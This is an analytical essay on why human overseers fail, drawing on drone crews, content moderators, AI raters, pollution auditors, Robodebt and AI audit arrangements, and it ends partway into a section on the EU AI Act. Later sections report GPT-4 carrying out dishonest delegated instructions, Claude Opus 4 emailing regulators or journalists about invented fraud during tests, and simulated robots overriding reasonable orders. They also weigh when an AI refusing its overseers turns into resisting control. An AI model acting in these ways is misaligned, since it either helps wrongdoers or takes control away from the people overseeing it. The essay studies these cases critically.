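*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from about 370 members of drone units. The questionnaires covered 16 kinds of combat event seen remotely, support from colleagues and leaders, and three aspects of moral injury: witnessing wrongs, committing them and feeling betrayed.

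The events were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support was. Events that involved non-combatants or made people feel responsible mattered most, especially for distress over what they had witnessed. Support, particularly from leaders, was mainly associated with a weaker sense of betrayal.

The researchers sensibly recommend training leaders to give better support, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Someone who feels betrayed by their leaders will probably also rate them as unsupportive, so the two questionnaires may partly measure the same opinion. The researchers also tested whether support softened the effect of bad events. Significant results were two to three times as common as chance would produce, but most of the tests were not significant, and some of the patterns were more complicated than support simply protecting people. People with the worst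 injuries may also have left the service before anyone could survey them.

The result about responsibility creates a difficulty for anyone designing oversight. Organisations want overseers to feel responsible for what they approve, because people who don't may stop checking. Yet among drone crews, a sense of responsibility went with more moral injury. An organisation that asks an overseer to feel responsible for serious harm should at least give them enough time and authority to prevent it. (Whether working through a screen makes it easier to do harm is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

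### What content moderators do

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. Most work for outsourcing companies that serve platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. According to earlier accounts they cite, moderators review disturbing material for eight to ten hours a day and cannot skip an item for being too graphic.

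How long a moderator spends on each decision varies widely. One TikTok moderator gave the example of a quota of 20 reported videos an hour, or three minutes each. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes moderators who review hundreds or thousands of items a day. A moderator who reviews 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. Moderators elsewhere have described pressure to decide within seconds. These figures come from workers' descriptions and simple division, and nobody in either study timed the decisions.

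Companies also measure how accurate moderators are and how much of the time they are active in the system. The same TikTok moderator said that someone who finishes the hour's videos early has to keep refreshing an empty queue, because managers send warning letters when the activity figure drops. The figure can therefore include time when there was nothing to review.

### Questionnaires, interviews and a lawsuit

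Of the African moderators, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. Their average score was 21.9, on a scale where scores above 20 indicate at least moderate-to-severe distress. The average was 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators from other parts of the world.

Some of this gap may come from how the researchers found participants. They advertised in moderators' online groups, with help from members, and people in such groups may be angrier or more unwell than other moderators. Of the 134 participants, 83 had already left the job. The researchers also did not recruit anyone still moderating for Meta, because the company might be watching those workers closely.

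Former TikTok moderators scored about four points higher than current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting harm, which their interviews support. One father described flashbacks and avoiding his child so that his distress would not affect her. But those who suffered most may have been the most likely to leave, and losing the job can also be harmful. Among former moderators, those with no other work scored about four points higher than those who had found some. Current moderators may also have been more careful about what they admitted.

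Gauthier and her co-authors tested how far such questionnaires can be trusted. Among 166 moderators working for international contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48% above the cut-off for probable depression. The researchers also gave 19 moderators in the United States the same questionnaires and full diagnostic interviews. Five of the 19 (26%) scored above the PTSD cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of them.

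The interviewers found that three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 data labellers and technical support workers in the comparison group. Eleven moderators had suffered from major depression at some point, compared with seven people in the other group. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small, and some of the depression may have started before the job, since nobody examined the moderators beforehand. The questionnaires gave a PTSD rate five times as high as the interviews did, so survey figures for "probable" PTSD are better read as a sign of how many people need a proper assessment.

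The best-known clinical diagnoses come from a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta and its contractor Samasource. Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with PTSD and other conditions. Lawyers filed his reports with the employment court in Nairobi on 4 December 2024. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reported that the other conditions included generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. The article also drew on sworn statements, internal emails and confidentiality agreements in the court records of 30 former workers.

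Kanyanya stated in an affidavit, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, that many of the people he examined were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating. A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence than a questionnaire that these particular people were ill. It cannot show how common such illness is among moderators, because people who join a lawsuit over psychological harm are likely to be those who were harmed. This selection would tend to overstate the rate of illness, whereas the Air Force results may understate it because admitting to symptoms could end an operator's career. The diagnoses were also evidence for one side of a dispute.

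### An experiment that measured errors

Moderators see the same false claims many times, and repetition can make a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether this happens to professional moderators. Their first experiment involved 199 people at a global moderation company, mostly from India and the Philippines.

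Inquirer's *Online content moderators can fall for misinformation* describes a study in which content moderators first rated how interesting some headlines were. After an unrelated questionnaire, they judged whether 48 headlines were true, including some they had just seen. They were more likely to rate a false headline as true if they had seen it before, so people whose job includes removing false claims were coming to believe some of them.

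In a later test with a larger sample from the general public, the researchers asked people to judge how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. These people made better judgements when they saw the headlines again. Lin and colleagues report that such prompts also protect professional moderators.

Other research supports the idea that the task matters more than a general warning. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no illusory truth effect when people concentrated on accuracy. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that telling participants some of the information might be false made no significant difference. An organisation could apply this cheaply by changing what it asks reviewers to do. A moderator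 asked only whether a post contains nudity or threats has no reason to consider whether its claims are true, and may come to believe false ones without noticing.

The experiment says nothing about distress, since a cheerful moderator on the first day of work could make the same mistake.

### People who rate AI answers

Some moderators have also helped train AI systems. Abdelkadir and colleagues write that Kenyan moderators at Sama (formerly Samasource) labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer. The findings on moderators are directly relevant to that kind of work.

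A rater who compares two answers about tax or cooking sees nothing so disturbing, but the job may still be bad for them. In the American study, 31% of the 26 data labellers and support workers scored above the cut-off for probable depression. Ten of them reported hazardous drinking, compared with two of the 19 moderators. The 26 included customer service staff, who deal with frustrated clients all day, so the results may reflect their work more than the labellers'.

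Time and pay probably affect the quality of ratings more than distress does. Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison and needs six minutes to do one carefully (the figures are invented). Careful work would earn $10 an hour, while skimming each pair of answers in two minutes would earn $30. A three-minute limit would push even a conscientious rater towards skimming. Hurried people can approve answers that merely look right, as the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed.

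A rater's fastest way to finish would be to paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The developer would then be paying for human judgement but getting the chatbot's preferences, including any biases it shares with the model in training. Planted comparisons with known answers would expose a rater who clicks at random, but not one whose chatbot answers them correctly. Tracking activity would not help much either, as the empty queue at TikTok shows. Piece rates and time limits reward this kind of cheating, but none of this establishes how many raters do it.

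Repetition may also affect honest raters. A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it in hundreds of answers, and raters choosing the more helpful answer are not thinking mainly about truth. If the illusory truth effect works here as it did with headlines, the claim will seem more plausible each time they read it. Asking raters to judge accuracy before helpfulness would be an easy remedy to test.

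### Do distressed overseers make worse decisions?

Most of these studies did not measure errors, so they cannot confirm the plausible assumption that exhausted or traumatised people miss more.

| Study | Participants | What it measured | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouma and colleagues | 426 drone crew | Burnout and sources of stress | Not measured |
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 drone crew | PTSD symptoms | Not measured |
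| Scheiman and colleagues | 72 drone crew | Sleepiness, stress and fatigue | Crews' own ratings of their performance |
| Colon Rivera and colleagues | About 370 drone personnel | Moral injury and support | Not measured |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 185 moderators and 26 other workers | Symptoms and diagnoses | Not measured |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 moderators | Distress and wellbeing | Not measured |
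| Lin and colleagues | 199 moderators in the first experiment | Belief in headlines | False headlines rated as true |

Some symptoms would clearly make the work harder. In the Air Force survey, 77% of the operators who fitted the PTSD pattern had difficulty concentrating, compared with 12% of the others. Even among operators without the pattern, 32% had trouble sleeping.

But other symptoms could have the opposite effect. About 60% of operators with the PTSD pattern described themselves as "superalert" or on guard, compared with 9% of the others. In signal detection terms, such operators might adopt a looser criterion, catching more threats but also raising more false alarms. For a drone crew, a false alarm could mean treating a farmer as a fighter.

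Moderators describe something closer to numbness. One said that a person in a road crash came to seem "just funny" and not real, and another said that terrible things had become normal to him. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, an interview study, also reports cynicism and detachment. Someone who finds violence normal may need to see something worse before reporting it, which is in effect a stricter criterion. If a workforce includes both numb and over-alert people, its average catch rate may seem acceptable even though individual decisions vary widely.

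Poor performance can also cause distress, because a moderator with low accuracy scores gets warnings from management and may lose the job. A survey that found distressed moderators to be less accurate would therefore not prove that distress had caused the errors.

Moderation companies already have much of the data needed to investigate this, because they score each moderator's accuracy. Researchers could plant known violations in the queue, record catch rates and false alarms, and compare them with symptoms measured from the first week of work onwards. They would have to keep moderators' answers about their symptoms from employers. All 15 moderators Abdelkadir's team interviewed complained that company counselling was not confidential, and several said that what people told counsellors reached managers. Workers who expect their answers to reach managers will not answer honestly, and some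 might reasonably refuse to take part.

Employers should improve working conditions without waiting for such a study, because the suffering is reason enough. But an organisation that wants to know whether its overseers catch errors has to test them.

### Shorter shifts and limits on exposure

Scheiman and her co-authors recommend a return to eight-hour shifts. This fits the crews' ratings of their own performance, which on both shifts averaged above zero after six hours but had fallen to zero or below after nine. However, the squadron would need more people, and it had lengthened its shifts because it had too few. Leaders in special operations also often waived the Air Force's existing rules on crew rest to meet demand for missions, and a limit on hours does little if managers can lift it whenever they are short of staff.

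The squadron also tried blue lighting to keep crews awake, but 87% of those asked said it did little or nothing to reduce their fatigue.

Many employers seem to limit the time moderators spend on disturbing material. Moderators in Gauthier's international sample averaged three hours a day on it, and the Americans just under five. Within these ranges, the number of hours did not predict PTSD or depression. In the African survey, however, where two thirds of moderators saw distressing content several times a day, more frequent exposure was associated with more distress. The two results are compatible, since limits may keep exposure below the level at which it makes much difference, or the hours in Gauthier's study may have varied too little to reveal an effect. Neither study compared moderators with a limit to similar moderators without one.

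Gauthier and colleagues also suggest rotating moderators into other work for weeks or months at a time, but they did not test this. Rotation would give an overseer a break from both the content and the monotony. The rotating shifts that drone crews complain about are different, because they change when people work but not the task.

### Hiding the content

Some tools protect moderators by covering part of an image in grey. A former TikTok moderator said that with this feature "you're going to miss a violation", because it can hide the detail that shows which rule a post breaks. Missed violations lower a moderator's accuracy score, so moderators have a reason not to use the feature. One interviewee's complaint does not establish how many violations the feature hides, but protecting overseers conflicts with accurate judgment whenever they need to see the harm to judge it.

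Several moderators would prefer software to remove the worst material automatically and sort the rest by type, so that they know what is coming. This could spare them a lot of distress, but it would also make violations rarer in the material they review, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would then miss a larger share of those violations. Employers who adopt such filters should measure catch rates again.

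Mental exercises look less promising. *No evidence of protection* reports that imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass did not reduce psychological harm in content moderation.

### Colleagues, counsellors and managers

*Content moderator coping strategies* reports an anonymous survey in which most moderators coped by turning to colleagues. Doing so was associated with lower distress, but using wellbeing services was not. This is weak evidence against the services, because people may use them only when they are already struggling, which would hide any benefit. In Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had told more people about some aspect of their work also had less severe symptoms. Confidentiality agreements, which stop many African moderators from discussing the job with family or friends, may therefore remove a useful form of support.

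The leaks were one reason the African moderators avoided company counselling. They also described counsellors with no training in trauma, one of whom made a moderator relive a disturbing image by asking about its worst part. There were also too few counsellors. One interviewee calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, when more than 200 were on shift. Moderators asked for therapists from outside the company, who would have less to fear from its managers.

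Even good counsellors cannot reduce moderators' workload or renew their work permits. Many of the moderators had moved abroad for the job and were living on expired permits, afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. One said his therapist had passed his concerns to the head of the wellness department and was still waiting for a reply.

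## Experiments and cases on overseers who go along with wrongdoing

Shorter shifts and better counselling make no difference to an overseer who sees the harm and lets it through anyway.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's AI agent drafts decisions on claims. One reviewer notices that the agent is refusing valid claims, but she has a quota of 60 files a day and her manager complains whenever she reopens one, so she approves the refusals. Her colleague approves them because he earns a bonus for each refused claim. Their director told the agent to refuse more claims and expects both of them to sign.

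These people are all complicit overseers, but they need different remedies. The woman with the quota might do the job properly if she had more time and could object safely. Her colleague needs a different pay scheme. Neither change would stop the director, who sets both the quota and the pay. Someone outside his authority has to stop him, or the people and machines he relies on have to refuse to help him.

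### Moral disengagement and moral buffers

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the mental steps by which people who think of themselves as decent do or permit harm without feeling responsible for it. He described eight steps, and several come easily to an overseer. The reviewer at the insurer can tell herself that her manager wanted the claims closed, or that the agent made the decision and she only signed it. She can call a wrongful refusal a "case closure", or avoid opening the file so that she never learns whom the refusal hurt.

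*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that a computer interface can make this easier by acting as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. One example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it to be consulted as one opinion among others, but a tired doctor could feel that the computer had decided to end life support. Another example is a planning tool for missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

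Cummings's main evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. (The shocks were fake.) Cummings reports that 35% of participants refused to go on when the victim was out of sight, and 70% when they could see him. The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When he was in the same room but they didn't have to touch him, 60% refused.

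Drone crews work thousands of miles from their targets, but they see the damage on their screens and some suffer moral injury, so physical distance cannot be the only factor. Milgram's participants in the remote condition saw and heard almost nothing of the victim, and an overseer reading an approval prompt sees and hears even less. A request to "close 412 accounts" leaves out the people who will lose their pensions. What a screen shows can therefore affect how easily people permit harm and how much it troubles them afterwards.

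Cummings does not report an experiment in which a different interface made people more willing to do harm. The closest evidence she cites is interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. She also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to justify their performance. A similar study of pilots by Mosier's team found no significant effect. Both studies concerned honest mistakes, so neither shows whether having to justify their performance deters people who are content to let harm happen.

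### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people behave worse when a machine carries out the wrongdoing for them. In the basic task, a participant saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest participant would make 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a 6 would make 60.

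Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. The range in the last row of the table comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
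|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People who wrote explicit rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 for every 2. People who used the dial could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Many chose a setting between the two ends, so not everyone who used the dial clearly meant to cheat. But between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could.

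In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more of them to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so with each interface. It seems that people did not seek out a way to cheat without saying so, though many cheated this way when the interface allowed it.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. Human agents carried out only 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they earned more by complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second task, participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of the fully dishonest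 requests and GPT-4 with 61%.

Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the instructions. Reminding the models that dishonesty was wrong helped somewhat. The most effective warning forbade the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. It reduced the odds of compliance by about 99% in the die-roll task, and a similar warning reduced them by about 94% in the tax task. But someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule against it, and the person best placed to add that rule is often the one giving the dishonest instruction.

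The models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The results about people should hold for longer, although the stakes were a few cents and nobody risked punishment. They apply most directly to the insurer's director. He can tell an agent to "reduce payouts by 15%" instead of writing "refuse valid claims", which would make him face what he is asking for and which a clerk might refuse to do.

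### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Like the reviewer who earns a bonus for refusals, many professional auditors have a financial incentive to reach a particular verdict, because their income depends on pleasing the firm they audit. Tirole's model of bribed supervisors suggests that changing the payments should change the reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this prediction with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

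Many factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules were sensible on paper, such as that an auditing firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

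The researchers randomly chose about half of the study's 473 factories for a new system. They assigned an auditor to each of these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate received 35,000.

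Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. Their honesty depended on the terms of the job, so it may be possible to improve oversight without replacing the overseers.

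The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Accurate reports seem to have mattered most where the regulator was likely to act on them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

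Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they cannot say how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since auditors reported sharply higher pollution as soon as it began. The changes also seem to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and repeat measurements would be a weak incentive if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. The study lasted only two years, and with more time the factories might have found ways to influence the engineers as well.

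### Who chooses the AI auditors

AI companies are about to hire auditors on terms much like those Gujarat's auditors used to work under. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

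The companies later agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will hire its own auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may start without an agreed standard to audit against.

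Two commentaries from the auditing business also point to gaps. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that auditors need rules of their own, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Such undercutting seems to have happened in Gujarat, where the going price did not cover the cost of a proper audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would presumably benefit from stricter rules, but the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to take her question seriously.

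Anthropic and OpenAI let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

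METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger because METR has broad access and Anthropic has no veto. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so it is harder for one lenient evaluator to hide a problem, but an agreed scope may leave that problem out of every evaluator's review. Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but banks do not choose their examiners.

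A version of the Gujarat reform for AI would have a public body or a common fund assign and pay the evaluators, and a second team repeat a random share of their tests. This would be harder than checking a chimney, where two engineers can measure the same smoke with the same equipment. Evaluators don't yet have an agreed way to measure whether a company's monitoring of its models works. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so the pool for random assignment would be small. Companies might also have little reason to change without a regulator willing to act on a bad report.

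### Twenty seconds for each target

In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who described having almost no time to investigate targets chosen by an AI system. They said the army used the system, called Lavender, during the war in Gaza, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was male, and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

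The officers also said the army knew from an earlier sample check that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, an officer who approved 50 names a day would approve about five wrong ones.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful. The officers were anonymous and nobody has published the relevant logs, so outsiders cannot tell how common 20-second reviews were.

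If the testimony is accurate, fatigue was probably not the main problem. Fifty 20-second reviews take about 17 minutes. The officers had other duties, but this workload alone would not have stopped them from spending two minutes on each name. They said their superiors had authorised them to rely on the system's lists and kept demanding more targets. A rested officer under the same orders might have approved names just as quickly.

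The testimony also contains a trace of a moral buffer. The *Guardian* quoted one officer as saying, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He also said that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Filler (2026) warns in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders may use AI systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. The officer's comparison is a reasonable argument for using a machine, but it is hard to distinguish from that pretext.

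### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is much better documented, because a royal commission could demand papers and question witnesses under oath. Its 2023 report concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. The central fault was in how the scheme calculated income. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only annual income, so the scheme often spread that income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, as if the person had been working while claiming benefits. A court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

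Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year omitted the warning and included a forecast of large savings. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department in charge of the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated. Campbell told the commission that the omission had been an oversight.

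The EDPS calls the staff who processed these debts complicit. Whether that is right depends partly on what happened to people who objected, and the commission heard from one. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the debts were wrong and wrote to Campbell. Staff could evidently see the fault and report it, but the scheme continued for more than two years after her warnings.

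More attentive clerks would have made little difference. They might have corrected individual debts, but the error was in the method, and the people who could change it wanted the savings. Some staff may well have stopped caring, as the EDPS believes, but the commission's findings give a stronger reason to examine who set their targets.

### The moral crumple zone

Investigators often start with the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an overseer who takes the blame without having had much control. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the early blame went to operators struggling with confusing equipment.

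The American army's Patriot missile system shows how little control an operator may have, even with the formal final say. In Iraq it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to Cummings, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crew had ten seconds to veto what the computer proposed.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators had faulted both her and Uber, but only she faced a criminal charge.

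A company can shift blame onto a human reviewer by adding one who has 20 seconds per case and no real power to refuse, even though such a reviewer adds little safety. To tell whether that reviewer was complicit or powerless, an investigator has to find out what the reviewer knew, what they could have done, and what would have happened to them if they had objected.

Fear of blame might make the reviewer with the bonus more careful, but a powerless reviewer can only respond by refusing everything or making sure the paperwork looks right.

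### Should an AI system refuse?

Organisations that do wrong have always needed people to carry it out, and some of those people refuse. In the die-roll and tax experiments, human agents refused far more often than GPT-4 did. If an insurer replaces its clerks with an AI agent that always obeys, its director no longer needs to persuade anyone to take part in wrongdoing. An AI agent that refused would restore a check that the organisation had lost, perhaps without noticing.

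In the analysis of the off-switch game, an AI system gains nothing by deferring to an overseer who allows harmful actions more readily than good ones.

Yet the system has to recognise an overseer who is going along with wrongdoing, and it usually has only part of the relevant information. An instruction to delete financial records might be a cover-up or a routine deletion that privacy law requires. Apparent evidence of wrongdoing might come from an outsider who wants the system to stop trusting its owner, or from a safety team running a test. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about fraud that the testers had invented.

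The most serious objection is about who decides. Oversight is supposed to protect people when the AI system's own judgement is wrong. If the system follows its overseers only when it approves of them, a system with bad values can escape correction by concluding that its overseers are corrupt. It might be entirely sincere. Its mistakes would also spread further than a person's, because many copies of the same model could make the same misjudgement on the same day. (The simulated robots of Milli and colleagues, which overrode reasonable orders, had a milder form of this trouble.)

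Both arguments can be right, because "refusing an overseer" covers two different things. An agent that declines to write a false refusal letter leaves the director as powerful as he was without the agent, since he can write the letter himself or use another system. An agent that hides from its operators, sabotages their work or resists being switched off takes control away from them. Human oversight can still work if agents often decline tasks, even mistakenly, but it may not if they resist control.

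### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector, meaning it may disagree and decline to take part. But Claude should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people seizing power have historically needed, and asks it to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power even if the request comes from Anthropic.

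It also covers what Claude should do if someone steals the model, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown or retraining. This limits the damage if Claude is wrong about the misconduct, but it also means Claude would do little to stop real misconduct.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Minimising harm is another of its five main values. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told models not to take it upon themselves to enforce laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example of what to avoid.

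Both companies let their models decline harmful work, and both want people to stay in control. Anthropic writes more about what should happen when the overseer is the problem, including when the overseer is Anthropic. The companies' documents describe how they want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way.

### Between obeying and resisting

The simplest option for an AI system is to decline openly. The insurer's agent could say that it will not draft denials of claims that meet the policy's terms, and carry on with the rest of its work. If it quietly did the task badly instead, the overseer would have a false idea of what it was doing. An open refusal lets an innocent overseer explain the instruction, and it leaves a record for an auditor to find. Under the constitution, Claude should preferably raise its concerns before it starts a task, because a half-finished task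 can do more harm than one that is finished or never begun.

The agent could also refer the matter to a second person. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude ask for further authorisation and report concerns through a channel that an authorised person has set up. For now, it asks Claude to rule out reporting to outsiders without permission. Anthropic accepts that such reports might be justified in principle but does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet.

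A rough calculation supports that caution. Suppose, using invented figures, that one instruction in 1,000 is part of a fraud, and that an AI system recognises 90% of the fraudulent instructions but wrongly suspects 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 instructions, it would suspect nine fraudulent ones and about 100 innocent ones. If it reported every suspicion to the police, more than nine in ten reports would accuse someone who had done nothing wrong. If it asked a colleague to check instead, a short explanation would resolve most of those cases.

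The second person has to be independent of the first, or the referral achieves nothing. At the insurer, the agent should not send its concern to someone who reports to the director. In Robodebt, Taylor's warnings went up to the people responsible for the scheme. An organisation could name a contact in advance, such as an auditor who answers to the board, and prevent managers from changing the contact on their own. This safeguard would still depend on the board wanting to know about wrongdoing, and a private individual using an agent at home has no board. In those cases the agent can decline to help, but it cannot prevent the harm without taking the kind of control that oversight is meant to prevent it from having.

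## Rules and designs that plan for a fallible overseer

An insurer can choose whether to give its reviewers more time or to give its AI agent an independent person to report to. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants or assess claims for welfare benefits.

### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

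A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of photographs. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the second person where an error may do the most harm. Even where the rule applies, two people who compare the same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

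None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. They now take effect on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

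If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare agency that introduces an AI system in November 2027 could wait almost three years to comply. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in the same month might never have to comply if it never changes the system much.

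The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

### The article and the four conditions

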